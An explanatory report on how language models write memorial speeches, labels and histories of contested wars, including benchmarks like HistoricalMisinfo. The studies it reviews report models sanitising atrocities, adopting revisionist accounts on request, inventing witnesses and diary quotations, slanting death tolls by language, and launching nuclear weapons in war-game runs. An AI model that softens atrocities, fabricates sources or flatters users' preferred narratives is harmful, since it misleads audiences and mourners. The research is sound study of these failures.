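> They were teachers, drivers and farmers, and they became the best of us. The Third Company fought with honour from the first day to the last. They never asked for thanks. When our children want to know what it means to be Arvenian, we can bring them to this stone and tell them to live as the Third Company lived. Some people abroad would like us to be ashamed of our defenders, but we are proud of every one of them and always will be.

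This version fails because the company did not fight with honour to the last day, and "every one of them" includes four convicted murderers. Deleting those two phrases wouldn't be enough, because a child told to live as the company lived will conclude that it did nothing terrible. The remark about people abroad also dismisses the prisoners' families as enemies of the town.

The second version limits itself to the people who died at the bridge:

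> This morning I want to speak only about those thirty-one. Pavel was learning to repair clocks. Ana Velis taught half of this town to read, and she carried ammunition to the bridge in her school bag. Tomas Reth couldn't sing, but he sang anyway. Their families have had thirty-two years of birthdays without them, and nothing we do here gives any of that time back. But some people in Varn today were born because their parents got out, and they should know whom to thank. I want to tell the families that we are grateful to the people you lost, and that we still say their names.

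It passes at the cemetery, where families have come to mourn those thirty-one people. All of them died before the prisoners were shot, so leaving out the brickworks gives listeners no false belief about the dead. It fails at the monument, because that ceremony honours the whole company and the mayor speaks there for the town. Her listeners would take the speech as Varn's account of the company, and it would omit a mass murder.

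The third version includes both events:

> We also have to remember 20 April. The fighting here was over when members of the Third Company took seventeen unarmed Tolmari prisoners to the brickworks and shot them. It was murder. The thirty-one were already dead and had no part in it, but some of the men who did it had stood beside them on this bridge. Many of us are alive because of what the company did here, and we are grateful. We also live in the town where those prisoners died, and their families should hear us say so. We will now read the names of the thirty-one, and then the names of the seventeen.

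This version passes. It thanks the company for one act and condemns another, and it separates the two by date, place and people, which should help listeners who find it hard to admire soldiers and condemn them at the same time. It doesn't blame the dead for what others did. But Pavel's mother will hear about a murder in a speech about her son, so the mayor should talk to her beforehand. The mayor should also ask the prisoners' families whether they want their relatives' names read in Varn.

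The model should give the mayor the third version with a short note about the court's findings, since she may not know about them, and offer the second for the cemetery. If she refuses to mention the prisoners, the model can still help her honour the thirty-one, but it should not write that the whole company fought with honour. A speech that spent both minutes on the brickworks would also fail, because the thirty-one did nothing there and their families came to remember them.

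An inscription's wording can set the same limits. "To the thirty-one members of the Third Company who died defending this bridge" is fair, but "To the heroes of the Third Company" also honours the company's murderers. A museum label about the company needs to include both the defence of the bridge and the murders.

### Whether the offended have a veto

Some people would object that the third version lets Tolmaris decide what Arvenians may say about their own dead. In Daily Philosophy's *Dan Demetriou on the Ethics of Colonial Monuments*, the philosopher distinguishes rejecting a monument because it honours a bad person or cause from rejecting it because it offends enough people, or the wrong people. If causing offence were reason enough to reject a ceremony, any group could stop one by being upset about it.

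Demetriou and Travis Timmerman disagree about a similar point in their exchange on Confederate monuments in the United States. Timmerman holds that there is strong moral reason to remove a monument that unavoidably harms a group who don't deserve it. Demetriou denies this in *The Racial Offense Objection to Confederate Monuments* (2018), and Timmerman replies that removing the monuments would minimise undeserved suffering. But suffering can't settle the matter alone. The memorial to the Srebrenica victims may distress a young Serb who grew up hearing that the massacre never happened, and who has done nothing to deserve the distress. It should stay anyway, because what it commemorates is true and the victims' families have a right to mourn.

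Archer and Matheson suggest starting with the victims' opinions. Victims may notice things that others miss, and listening to them is a way of showing respect. But victims can disagree, and even when they agree they may be wrong. The families of the seventeen prisoners can fairly demand that the mayor neither deny the murders nor praise the men who committed them, but not that Pavel's mother stop mourning her son.

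Families have a stronger claim over how others use their dead. When priests at Yasukuni have enshrined a Korean man's father as a kami against the family's wishes, the son's complaint is about more than hurt feelings, because the priests have used his father to serve a cause. People should also be free to stay away from ceremonies. Lim and Lai describe the pressure on people harmed by the British military to wear a red poppy, Britain's symbol of remembrance. A speech that treats absence as disloyalty puts similar pressure on them.

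### Whether it is cruel to correct mourners

The opposite objection, that nobody should argue with the bereaved, is often right. Suppose a veteran of the Third Company dies, and his widow asks a model for help with a eulogy in which she calls him the gentlest man she ever knew. His membership of the company doesn't prove that he was at the brickworks, and the model has no other evidence that he was. She is describing the man she lived with, so raising the murders would be cruel and wouldn't correct any error in the eulogy.

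But if she adds that nobody in the company ever hurt a prisoner, the model should tell her about the convictions in a note outside the eulogy and suggest a sentence she can vouch for, such as "He didn't talk about the war, and I never saw him be cruel to anyone." She can then mourn him without denying the deaths of seventeen men who had families of their own.

The case is hardest if the dead man was one of the four who were convicted. His widow may still mourn him, and at a small funeral where everybody knows about the trial, leaving out his conviction misleads nobody. The model can write about his patience with his grandchildren, but it can't write that he was innocent. If she wants to publish the same text in a newspaper as an account of his war service, it will mislead readers who have never heard of the trial, and the model should tell her so before she sends it. That will hurt her, but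 probably less than reading a letter from a prisoner's daughter correcting it in the next issue.

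## How models retell contested wars when tested

Several research teams have measured what language models write about contested events, and the largest of these tests includes memorial texts. *Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (Ortu, Yook and colleagues, 2026) introduces HistoricalMisinfo, a benchmark of test questions about 500 events from 45 countries and regions, including wars, genocides, territorial disputes and colonial rule.

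For each event, the researchers wrote two short accounts, one based on mainstream scholarship and the other on a distortion that a government or political movement has promoted. The factual account of 1979, for example, describes a large Chinese offensive into Vietnam, which the other account calls a successful "self-defensive counterattack". Ortu and colleagues call the second kind revisionist, meaning propaganda and denial rather than honest revision based on new evidence.

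An AI model then turned each event into eleven requests that a user might make. These included a plain question and requests for a textbook chapter, a fact check, a social media post, a debate, a museum label of about 80 words and a commemorative speech of 350 to 400 words. Five models answered all 5,500 requests, producing 27,500 answers.

Three other models acted as judges. Each compared an answer with both accounts and decided whether it was closer to the factual one, and the majority verdict counted. The judges also gave each answer that failed a score from 1 to 4:

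1. **Fully revisionist:** the answer presents the distortion as the truth.
2. **Sanitisation:** the answer softens or omits the worst facts.
3. **False balance:** this includes answers that supply opposing views on request without concluding which is right.
4. **Mostly factual:** the answer admits the core facts but hedges or makes small errors.

The table shows the share of answers that failed, first for neutral requests and then for requests for the revisionist version. The middle column gives the lowest and highest rates from any single judge.

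| Model | Neutral requests (%) | Range across judges (%) | Revisionist requests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-3-mini | 10.6 | 7.9–18.1 | 83.9 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 11.5 | 8.3–28.2 | 80.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.9 | 11.2–25.6 | 94.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 21.4 | 18.5–33.4 | 96.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 31.6 | 28.5–39.1 | 96.9 |

### Sanitisation and false balance

Models rarely endorsed the distorted account outright. Among the failed answers to neutral requests, only 0.8 percent (GPT-4.1-mini) to 4.2 percent (Mistral-7B) scored 1. Sanitisation and false balance together made up 71.5 to 86.3 percent of these failures. Sanitised texts made up about 6 percent of all answers from GPT-4.1-mini and about 14 percent of all answers from Mistral-7B.

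Ortu and colleagues conclude that sanitisation was the main fault in every model, but by their own figures this is not true of Grok-3-mini, where false balance accounted for 44.7 percent of failures and sanitisation for at most 41.6 percent. They are more convincing when they argue that sanitised text is especially hard for readers to detect, as when a genocide is called "population displacement during conflict" or a famine "agricultural difficulties". Someone who reads that a famine never happened may look it up, but a reader with no background knowledge who sees only "agricultural difficulties" would not know there was a famine to check.

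*An Investigation into Value Misalignment in LLM-Generated Texts for Cultural Heritage* (2025) describes a similar case. Researchers asked a model why an American museum owned some of the Benin Bronzes, which come from a kingdom in what is now Nigeria. The answer emphasised that the museum had "purchased" them and played down that British forces had looted them in a colonial war. The researchers also asked about the removal of a Confederate general's statue. The answer presented the removal only as progress towards racial justice and left out people who see the statue as part of Southern heritage.

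The failure rates for neutral requests include some mild failures. About a quarter of Qwen3-32B's failures scored 4, meaning they admitted the core facts. Without those answers, its failure rate would fall from 13.9 to about 10.4 percent.

Some failures also look more like ignorance than sanitisation. Researchers asked a model for a museum label about a significant industrial accident in the Soviet Union in 1957, without naming it. They had in mind the explosion of a nuclear waste tank in the Urals, which contaminated villages and which Soviet officials hid. The model invented a dam breach that had killed hundreds of people. That label would mislead visitors badly, but it doesn't repeat Soviet propaganda. Developers would need to fix the two faults differently, by providing a source when the model lacks the facts and by changing its training or instructions when it has the facts but softens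 them.

### Why speeches and labels did worse

Models failed most often when writing social media posts, museum labels, debates and commemorative speeches, and least often when writing fact checks, textbook chapters and structured records with fields such as dates and casualties. Ortu and colleagues suggest that short formats leave little room for detail, and that labels and speeches encourage a model to tell a story instead of checking facts. Requests for sources or casualty figures may encourage it to check facts instead.

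The researchers didn't vary length and purpose separately, so these explanations remain guesses. Length can't be the only reason, because the speeches failed more often than the answers to plain questions despite being more than twice as long. The purpose of the text probably matters too. A model learns to write speeches from existing ones, many of which were part of a commemorative narrative, so it may copy their usual omissions along with their style.

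The scoring partly explains the result for debates. The requests were for balanced arguments for and against a claim, but the judges had instructions to fail an answer unless readers would finish it knowing that the factual account was right. A model could therefore fail by doing what the user had asked. This problem does not affect the results for museum labels and speeches. A eulogy can fairly leave out some crimes, but the speeches requested here were about the contested events themselves, so in most cases leaving out the worst facts would mislead the audience.

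Based on these results, one possible remedy is for a model to first record who did what to whom, how many people died and what the evidence is, and then write the label or speech from that record. The researchers did not test this approach, but it would let anyone checking the text see at once which facts were missing.

More exact instructions may help too. *The Rashomon Wikipedia* (2026) tested four ways of asking a model to summarise conflicting claims from the Romanian and Turkish editions of Wikipedia about the Night Attack at Târgoviște, Vlad the Impaler's 1462 raid on an Ottoman camp. Given a standard request for a neutral summary, the model tried to resolve the disagreement and often adopted one side's version, for example on whether the raid had succeeded. These summaries scored 0.47 for neutrality on a scale from 0 to 1. An instruction to preserve the conflict raised the score to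 1.00, mainly because the model then attributed each disputed claim to Romanian or Turkish sources.

That instruction suits a medieval battle whose outcome is disputed, but it would produce false balance about Srebrenica. A developer would therefore also have to tell the model to state established facts without attribution.

### Requests for the revisionist version

In the second part of their experiment, Ortu and colleagues kept the eleven formats but wrote requests that pushed for the distorted account. The imagined user might ask for a patriotic perspective or want to defend a country against "false accusations". Failure rates rose to between 80.7 and 96.9 percent. The researchers call this a fundamental limitation of current safety training.

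The increase is too large to blame on unreliable judges, but some of the answers counted as failures may have been acceptable. A pupil may need the government's case for a debate, and the Franco-German textbook asks pupils to write partisan obituaries of Bismarck. A good answer to such a request makes clear whose view it gives and doesn't deny established facts. Under the judges' instructions, an answer that neutrally reported the requested arguments would usually score 3, which counts as a failure. The results for these requests show only pass or fail, so they don't distinguish an answer that says "Soviet officials said that the reports were foreign lies" from one that says "The reports were foreign lies."

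The judges also disagreed about which models resisted best. Two gave GPT-4.1-mini the lowest failure rate, about 72 percent. The third gave it almost 90 percent and gave Qwen3-32B the lowest rate. The experiment is therefore good evidence that all five models usually went along with such requests, but weak evidence about which one to prefer.

### How reliable the scores are

No professional historians took part in the study. The researchers wrote both accounts of every event, mostly from English-language or Western sources. Any mistake in an account affects every score for that event. The researchers acknowledge these limitations and have published the accounts so that others can correct mistakes.

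They also compared the judges with people. Five volunteers, all graduate students in language technology, rated 30 answers. Their majority verdict matched the judges' in 86.2 percent of cases, which was better than the agreement among the students themselves. The judges and the students still disagreed on about one answer in seven, a larger share than the neutral requests failed by either of the two best models, Grok-3-mini (10.6 percent) and GPT-4.1-mini (11.5 percent). The difference between those two models is therefore too small to be meaningful. The much larger gap between them and Mistral-7B is more trustworthy, because all three judges found it.

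The breakdown of failures by type is less certain than the totals. The judges' scores on the four-point scale matched exactly only 59 percent of the time. Decent evidence shows that outright endorsement was rare and softer faults were common, but it does not establish an exact split between sanitisation and false balance.

Seven countries supply 84.2 percent of the 500 events, and China alone supplies 100, so the results for most other countries depend on very few events. Answers about Estonia failed 49 percent of the time, but the benchmark contains only three Estonian events. Iran's failure rate of 53 percent comes from a single event. More data supports the comparison between Guinea, where answers failed 38 percent of the time on 50 events, and Germany, where they failed 11 percent of the time on 75. Ortu and colleagues suggest that models do worse where good documentation in English is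 scarce, which would put small nations at a disadvantage if few outsiders have written about their wars.

The researchers chose medium-sized models to keep costs down, and none is newer than the first half of 2025. The failure rates are therefore out of date for leading models, but the method would work just as well on new ones.

### Atrocities in wartime Ukraine

HistoricalMisinfo covers many countries but has only three events from Ukraine. In *High-Risk Memories?*, Makhortykh, Vziatysheva and Sydorova (2026) asked ChatGPT, Microsoft's Bing Chat and Google's Bard about the murder of Jews, Poles and Ukrainians in Ukraine during the Second World War. They collected the answers in September 2023, and all three applications have changed greatly since.

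The researchers wrote 74 questions about matters such as how many victims there were, who the perpetrators were and whether particular groups were guilty. They put each question to each application in English, Ukrainian and Russian, then compared the 666 answers with the findings of Western and Ukrainian experts. Even the best application matched the experts only about half the time. Accuracy also changed with the language of the question.

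Accuracy depended heavily on how well known an event was. In English, Bard and ChatGPT answered general questions about the Holocaust correctly about 70 percent of the time. The applications were usually accurate about Babyn Yar, the ravine in Kyiv where German forces shot around 33,000 Jews in September 1941. They did worse on the Lviv pogrom and a massacre in the town of Liubar that year, and generally worst on atrocities against Ukrainians. A test limited to the most famous crimes would therefore have overestimated their accuracy.

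ChatGPT gave a range of 30,000 to 60,000 deaths for Babyn Yar, which the researchers counted as partly right. The range suggests that historians are much less certain than they are. A model can therefore mislead readers with a range that looks cautious but is too wide, as well as with a number that is too exact.

Bard added false details in more than half of its answers, including quotations from invented witnesses. It falsely claimed that Bandera had rejected Nazi ideas and that the Germans had arrested him for declining to fight the Soviet Union. It also falsely claimed that Ukrainians had taken part in killing Jews only once, in the Lviv pogrom. These claims favour the heroic version of Ukrainian nationalism, although nobody had asked for it.

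The researchers also counted moralising statements, such as calling an event "horrific" or a "dark chapter", or stressing the importance of remembering. More than half of ChatGPT's answers in English and Russian contained one, compared with 20 to 25 percent of Bing Chat's. Bard often ended with a lesson about tolerance. Moralising also depended on who the victims were. For example, all of ChatGPT's English answers about atrocities against Ukrainians moralised, compared with about half of its answers on other subjects.

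Makhortykh and colleagues worry that this unevenness can rank one people's suffering above another's. The symmetry test supports their concern, since a writer who calls one massacre horrific needs a reason to describe a similar one in neutral terms. A high total is less of a problem, as "brutal" may be an accurate word for a massacre. Sermons at the end of an answer are easier to cut, because they take up space that could have gone to information about the victims or the perpetrators.

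The researchers asked each question only once in each language, although the same application can answer differently on another day. The 74 questions also covered several atrocities, so a figure for one atrocity in one language comes from few answers. The overall lack of accuracy is well supported, but results such as "all" or "none" for a single subject could change if the test were repeated.

Makhortykh and colleagues suggest that applications should refuse to answer when they lack the information to answer properly. That would be better than inventing a witness, but a bare refusal doesn't help a pupil who has to write about Liubar. The model could give the information it has, point out what is missing, and suggest where the pupil could look.

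### Models that speak as witnesses

Users sometimes ask a model to write as a soldier, a survivor or an official. In *Who Holds the Pen?*, Lamia, Hossain and Khan (2025) tested whether this produces caricatures. They chose 197 events from 2000 to early 2025, including military, political and environmental ones. For each event, they had GPT-4o write as someone directly affected and as someone more distant, such as an advocate or a diplomat.

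*CoMPosT* (2023) defines a caricature as a portrayal that both distinguishes its subject from others and exaggerates the subject's typical features, and the test uses this definition. Software could tell the invented speakers' accounts from neutral descriptions of the same events more than 92 percent of the time. To measure exaggeration, the researchers built a scale from two other sets of texts, one in which the model spoke as the person without mentioning the event and one in which it described the event without any speaker. An account scores high if its language is closer to the first set than to the second.

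Directly affected speakers averaged 0.458 on this scale and distant ones 0.384, a moderate difference. Two other models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, showed similar gaps. The researchers recommend restraint when a model speaks as someone directly affected. They also recommend giving the model accurate details of the event in the request.

It is less clear that the higher score shows distortion. Real survivors also talk about themselves more than diplomats do, and the researchers did not compare the texts with real testimony or ask people to rate them. They also counted anyone in operational control of an event as directly affected, so a North Korean officer who defends a missile test is in the same group as the survivor of a mine collapse. The study shows that GPT-4o gives different speakers clearly different voices, but it does not show that those voices are less true to life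 than the ones a historian would write.

Lamia and colleagues also estimated the probability that the two accounts of each event contradicted each other. The average was only 0.07, but a few pairs scored above 0.8, and the ten most contradictory came mainly from military, political and moral disputes. The researchers report that the average differed significantly from zero, which proves little because a probability can't fall below zero. The individual pairs are more informative. In one, about an Illinois governor who commuted 167 death sentences in 2003, a victim's relative described justice as "erased" while an advocate praised the governor's moral courage. The two speakers disagree about what the act meant but not about what happened, and software that detects contradictions can't easily distinguish these two kinds of disagreement.

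Grammar can also hide who did something. The North Korean officer says that the test "was carried out with precision", and a survivor of the mine collapse says "I lost friends". Across all the events, however, directly affected speakers used the passive only slightly more than distant ones, and often used it less. The researchers found no significant difference in insults, threats or other toxic language, so a filter for offensive words would not catch the other differences.

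An invented witness in a lesson or memorial speech may also lead listeners to think the person existed. The speaker can avoid this by quoting a real letter or diary, if one exists, and saying where it comes from. But a model asked for such a quotation may invent it.

### A schoolgirl's diary from 1944

Jordan Sand, a historian of Japan at Georgetown University, teaches a paragraph from the diary of Setsuko S., a 16-year-old schoolgirl who spent the later part of the Pacific War in the Japanese countryside. In August 1944 she wrote about the mass suicide of Japanese civilians on Saipan, which she had learned about from a newspaper repeating American reports. She hoped to be as strong as the women who had died. Two years later she was working as a nanny in Tokyo for an American family that went on to help pay for her to go to college.

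Her family printed the diary privately, and Sand's translation is not online. In *AI Is an Anti-Primary Source Machine*, Sand (2026) describes asking three chatbots what she had written about Saipan. Google's Gemini Pro replied that she was a typist on the island who had lost her faith in the war. It attributed the opening words "Now begins our cave life" to her, but they come from a soldier's diary that popular accounts often quote. ChatGPT invented several lines of quotation. DeepSeek correctly said that it knew of no public record of such a diary.

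Sand argues that chatbots oversimplify the historical record by relying on the most popular sources and crowding out minority voices. His example supports part of this argument. The girl was far from the battle and strongly patriotic, but Gemini Pro put her in the middle of the fighting and made her disillusioned, as English-language readers might expect. Her actual words are less comfortable to read but more useful for understanding how propaganda reached a teenager.

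Three answers about one unpublished diary can't show how chatbots treat voices that are on record, and Sand is reluctant to generalise from them. He suspects that invention is fundamental to how chatbots work, but DeepSeek's reply is evidence against this. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Give You a Smaller Slice of Knowledge Than Google* (2026) offers some broader evidence for his complaint about flattening. It reports an analysis of 27 systems in which even the most varied answers were nearly 19 percent less varied than a web search, though answers had become more varied over three years.

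Individual accounts matter to how a war is remembered because they often fit neither side's story. A lesson on Saipan that describes only "Japanese civilians" leaves out the girl who admired the suicides and later looked after American children. A teacher who has her diary can paste the relevant passage into the prompt so the model works from her words instead of guessing at them.

### What newer models can do

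Newer models know much more history. In *Lost in Historical Time?*, Trzoss, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) gave eight leading models the Polish school-leaving examination in history, including its essays, and the models scored close to the maximum. But they did consistently worse on Polish history than on global history. They also sometimes reasoned from what a source said instead of analysing it as a source. This mistake is serious in writing about war, because a model that takes a victory speech at face value will repeat its commemorative narrative as fact.

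In *The Implications of Fast History* (2026), the historian Mark Humphries reports that GPT-6.2 Astra can increasingly carry out historical research from beginning to end. A model that can look for evidence may be less likely to invent a dam breach. But it could still leave the worst facts out of a speech, since Ortu and colleagues found that the format of a text affects what models include. There seems to be no published test yet of how late-2026 models write speeches or labels about contested wars.

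The closest recent evidence concerns false claims in the news, and it is mixed. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that popular chatbots mostly debunked false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia, though the AI summaries above search results did worse. In the same week, the British fact-checkers Full Fact (2026) reported that several models had repeated false claims, including some about wars, even after Full Fact had published corrections. Both tests looked for false statements, so a museum label that says only that an American museum purchased its Benin Bronzes would pass either test, because the purchase took place.

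## Why the answer changes with the language of the question

A language model can give a lower death toll to someone who asks in Hebrew about an airstrike than to someone who asks in Arabic. Such differences can arise from the training text, which in each language reflects how its writers remember events. They can also arise from tuning, which adds the developer's preferences, and from web searches, which turn up local pages.

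### National memory in the training text

Steinert and Kazenwadel (2025), in *How user language affects conflict fatality estimates in ChatGPT*, measured how death tolls changed with the language of the question. They took airstrikes from a database of armed conflicts and repeatedly asked GPT-3.5, then the model behind ChatGPT, how many people each one had killed. They asked about Israeli strikes in Hebrew and Arabic, and about Turkish strikes on alleged Kurdish militants in Turkish and Kurdish. Estimates were 34 percent lower, give or take 11 percentage points, in the attacker's language than in the targeted group's. The model was also more likely in the attacker's language to deny that the strike had happened, or to describe an attack by the other side. They found the same tendency in a simpler check on GPT-4. Both models are now obsolete, but newer ones still learn by predicting text.

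A model asked a question in Arabic is likely to answer in Arabic, which it learned mostly from Arabic text. That text contains a great deal about strikes that killed many Arabs. If it includes little about the strike in question, the model tends to give a number that often appears near similar words, such as the death toll of a more famous attack. There may be hardly any Hebrew text about the same strike for the model to learn from.

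The amount of text in each language can't explain the pattern by itself. Arabic has far more speakers than Hebrew, and Kurdish far fewer than Turkish, yet the gap was in the same direction in both conflicts. Steinert and Kazenwadel also compared the model's death tolls with Arabic news reports from the days after each strike and found them too high in both languages, so the higher figure wasn't necessarily the more accurate one.

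Wikipedia, a common source of training text, can describe the same battle differently in different languages. Xia and Gomez-Zara (2026), in *Framing War Across Languages*, compared articles on 2,542 battles from 158 wars since 1900 in 20 language editions. They translated the articles into English and scored the verbs for how powerful and active they made each side appear. For example, "defeated" makes an army appear more powerful than "survived" does. Russian, Japanese and Hebrew articles presented their own side as more powerful and active than the enemy, but Arabic, Ukrainian and Vietnamese articles did the opposite. Russian articles also mentioned medals unusually often. "Award" made up 3 percent of the verbs in favourable descriptions of the Russian side, compared with 0.02 percent in the equivalent Japanese descriptions.

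Part of this reflects who won. The home side had won 61 percent of its battles in the Japanese edition but only about a third in the Arabic and Vietnamese editions. Differences remained for several languages, including Russian and Japanese, after the researchers allowed for each battle's outcome. Accounts were much more alike in languages whose speakers had not taken part in the war. A developer who suspects a slant in the Russian and Ukrainian accounts of a battle could compare them with Finnish or Portuguese ones. Agreement among those would be weaker evidence if their editors had translated the same English article.

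### Who invented the radio

Russians honour Alexander Popov every year on Radio Day as the inventor of radio, while Italians credit Guglielmo Marconi. In *Same question, different history*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 21 such disputes and asked eleven models about them in twelve languages. The 1,380 prompts included open questions ("Who invented the radio?") and questions that named two candidates. The researchers put each prompt to each model five times in June 2026 and got about 75,900 answers. Two of the models then recorded which inventors each answer named, but neither assessed its own answers.

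Most answers mentioned that people disagree, and only 4.6 percent presented a single inventor as settled fact. But the names in the answers depended on the language of the question. Popov appeared in 85 percent of answers to Russian questions and 48 percent of answers to questions in the other languages, a gap of 37 percentage points. Bi Sheng, who printed with movable type in China four centuries before Gutenberg, appeared more often in Chinese, by 19 points. The Brazilian aviator Alberto Santos-Dumont appeared more often in Portuguese, by 15 points. The Wright brothers and Isaac Newton appeared hardly any more often in English, because they were almost always named in every language.

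Asking in the language of an inventor's nation multiplied the odds of naming him by 1.80, with a 95 percent interval from 1.33 to 2.43. This figure allows for the length of the answer, the form of the question, and how prominent and how heavily commemorated the inventor is. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 50 percent chance means odds of 1. Multiplying by 1.80 gives odds of 1.80, which convert back to a chance like this:

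1.80 / (1 + 1.80) = 0.64

An inventor whom models would otherwise name half the time is thus named about 64 percent of the time. The same ratio raises a 90 percent chance only to about 94 percent. Popov was an extreme case. Before any adjustment, his odds of being named were roughly six times as high in Russian (5.67) as in the other languages (about 0.92).

The effect was stronger for inventors whom their nations honour with things such as holidays, banknotes and statues. Commemoration explains only part of it, because Choe Yun-ui, a Korean printer with none of the honours the researchers counted, still gained 11 points when the question was in Korean. The length of an inventor's Wikipedia article in the language of the question explained hardly any of the effect. Guey and colleagues suspect that the wider body of national text matters, but they had no access to the training data.

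The wording of the question also made a difference. Answers left out every rival 11.2 percent of the time when the question was open, compared with 3.1 percent when it named two candidates. Users who don't already know about a rival are therefore more likely to get a one-sided answer, although they most need to hear of him.

The models nearly always replied in the language of the question, so the experiment can't show whether reading Russian or writing it makes Popov more prominent. The two assessing models agreed on 98.4 percent of decisions about who was named, but people haven't yet checked a sample of the assessments.

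Much of this should carry over to war figures, since nations commemorate commanders at least as much as inventors and write about them mostly in their own languages. But the effect would probably look different. Answers in Polish and Ukrainian will both name Stepan Bandera, so counting names would show no difference even if one answer left out the killings in Volhynia. Sharing credit can be fair to both Popov and Marconi, but it can't resolve a dispute between a commander's admirers and his victims. Developers also tune models to be careful about massacres, which they have less reason to do for the telephone, and this may weaken the effect or introduce a different slant. Guey and colleagues warn that on more painful subjects each public could receive the version that flatters it most, but they did not test this.

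### The developer's country

In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) studied how language models judge people. They asked 19 models from eight countries to describe 3,991 political figures, including many soldiers, in the six official languages of the United Nations. The prompt was only "Tell me about" followed by the person's name. In a new conversation, the same model then read its description and rated on a five-point scale how favourably the writer probably viewed the person.

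Both the language and the developer's region affected how favourably models described people. Descriptions in Russian were relatively favourable to supporters of Russia or the Soviet Union, and Western models favoured people associated with human rights and minorities. The contrast was sharpest when the language matched the developer's region. American models writing in English were more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while Chinese models writing in Chinese were mostly more favourable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders.

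A model that rates its own writing may miss a slant that also affects its ratings. The researchers also included only people with Wikipedia summaries in all six languages, which excludes many local heroes, for whom the differences might be larger. A less favourable description isn't always biased, since an accurate biography of Stalin should leave a worse impression than a biography of someone he imprisoned. Buyl and colleagues don't say which models are neutral, and they doubt that neutrality is possible.

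The country where a model was developed does not reliably predict which country's view it favors. In *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025) gave four models neutral descriptions of 109 events from disputes among the United States, Britain, China and the Soviet Union. Each description came with two statements, one from each country's point of view, and the model had to choose the correct one or answer that both or neither were correct. GPT-4o-mini chose the American statement over the Chinese one 81 percent of the time. GigaChat, a Russian model, did so 71 percent of the time, and also chose American statements more often than Soviet ones.

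Asking the models to be unbiased had little effect, but telling them to answer as a Chinese patriot made all four choose the Chinese statement at least 93 percent of the time. Naming the country behind each statement had mixed results. It raised GPT-4o-mini's preference for the American side in disputes with Britain from 76 to 91 percent, but it made GigaChat mostly switch to calling American and Chinese statements equally correct.

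The researchers also swapped the countries' names, so that the American view appeared as China's and the Chinese view as America's. In these disputes, Llama-4-Maverick then called both statements wrong 76 percent of the time, up from 5 percent. Salnikov and colleagues suggest that the models were confused. But a statement that presents China's view as America's is misleading, so some of these answers may have been right. A preference for one side is also not a bias if that side's statement fits the evidence better, and the study had no independent measure of which statement did.

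Tuning may also explain why models respond differently to the same language. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, a study from August 2026, put models through war games in several languages. In two of the scenarios, three Claude models launched nuclear weapons 5 times in 180 runs in Japanese, but 52 times in English. Japanese writing about Hiroshima may contribute to this difference, but language can't fully explain it, because Gemini Flash 3, which also sometimes held back in English, showed no extra restraint in Japanese.

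### Search results and leading questions

A chatbot that searches the web in Finnish mostly finds Finnish pages, many of them from ministries and large companies. Pelevina and Mervaala (2026), in *Whose story wins?*, asked ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Mistral's chatbot about NATO, colonialism and climate policy in Finnish, Swedish and English. They collected answers in August 2025 and again over the following winter, and analysed them by close reading rather than counting.

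The researchers found that the language of the question mattered only "occasionally". Its slant mattered more. When they asked how NATO's growing presence undermined the security of Indigenous peoples, the chatbots drew on critical sources such as the Finnish Peace Committee. When they asked how it improved that security, the Western chatbots repeated defence ministry terms such as "deterrence". The views of the Sámi, the Indigenous people of the far north, were largely missing unless the question mentioned Indigenous peoples. DeepSeek sometimes gave China's official position on NATO, occasionally in Chinese.

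Finland and Sweden weren't on opposite sides of any of these questions, so a small language effect there is weak evidence about Hebrew and Arabic. The study shows that comparing languages isn't enough, because two people who ask in Finnish, one hostile to NATO and one friendly to it, can get answers that differ as much as answers given to people from two different nations.

### Where the languages agree

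*A Cross-Lingual Analysis of Bias in Large Language Models Using Romanian History* (Cocu, Cristia and Dumitran, 2025) suggests that models' answers vary least between languages on questions where historians agree. Thirteen models accepted or rejected 14 statements in Romanian, Hungarian, Russian and English. Their answers were nearly the same in all four languages on whether Ion Antonescu's wartime regime was responsible for the crimes of the Holocaust in Romania, but differed on national claims. Hungarian answers matched the overall majority only 38 percent of the time on whether Transylvania had been "predominantly Romanian" in 1918, when Romania was taking the region from Hungary.

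Part of that disagreement comes from the form of the question. The Hungarian census of 1910 recorded a little over half of Transylvania's people as Romanian speakers, and whether that counts as "predominantly" depends on the definition. The models could answer only yes or no, so they couldn't give the census figure, which would have been useful to both Romanian and Hungarian readers. Some of the variation was also chance, since even in a single language, models gave the same answer in four identical runs only 75 to 81 percent of the time. If a test asks only once in each language, this random variation can look like national bias.

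### The Chinese charge against Japan

On 29 July 2026 China's Foreign Ministry accused the Japanese right of using AI to whitewash Japan's invasion of China, according to Xinhua's *China says gravely concerned over use of AI to distort Japan's history* (2026). In September the state broadcaster, CCTV, described asking ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity about the war in Japanese (央视, *日本篡改完教材开始篡改AI！*, 2026). It said that most answers closely matched the positions of the Japanese right, and that answers to English questions showed traces of the same slant.

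CCTV's main example is the Nanjing massacre of 1937–38. It says American models advised users not to state without qualification that 300,000 people had died, because that was the Chinese side's figure. It also says most answers cited the National Archives of Japan, whose material calls the clash that began the full-scale war in July 1937 a "Japan-China military conflict" and refers to the massacre only as the "fall of Nanjing".

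The accusation changed as other outlets repeated it. CCTV attributed those phrases to the archive. In October, Feng's *Beijing condemns Tokyo's use of AI to whitewash war crimes* (2026) presented them as the output of AI models, as did People's Daily's *Japan's use of AI to distort history demands global vigilance* (2026) and, on 3 December, China Military Online's *Stay vigilant against Japan's new digital and AI-driven "whitewashing" tactics* (2026). The difference is serious because a chatbot can cite an archive page about the fall of the city and still describe the massacre in full.

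The advice about the death toll doesn't clearly soften the account either. A Chinese court put the number of dead above 300,000 in 1947, the Tokyo court put it above 200,000, and historians have since given a wide range of figures, partly because they count different areas and periods. A model is right to say where the 300,000 figure comes from, as long as it states the massacre as a fact and gives the same range to someone who asks in Chinese.

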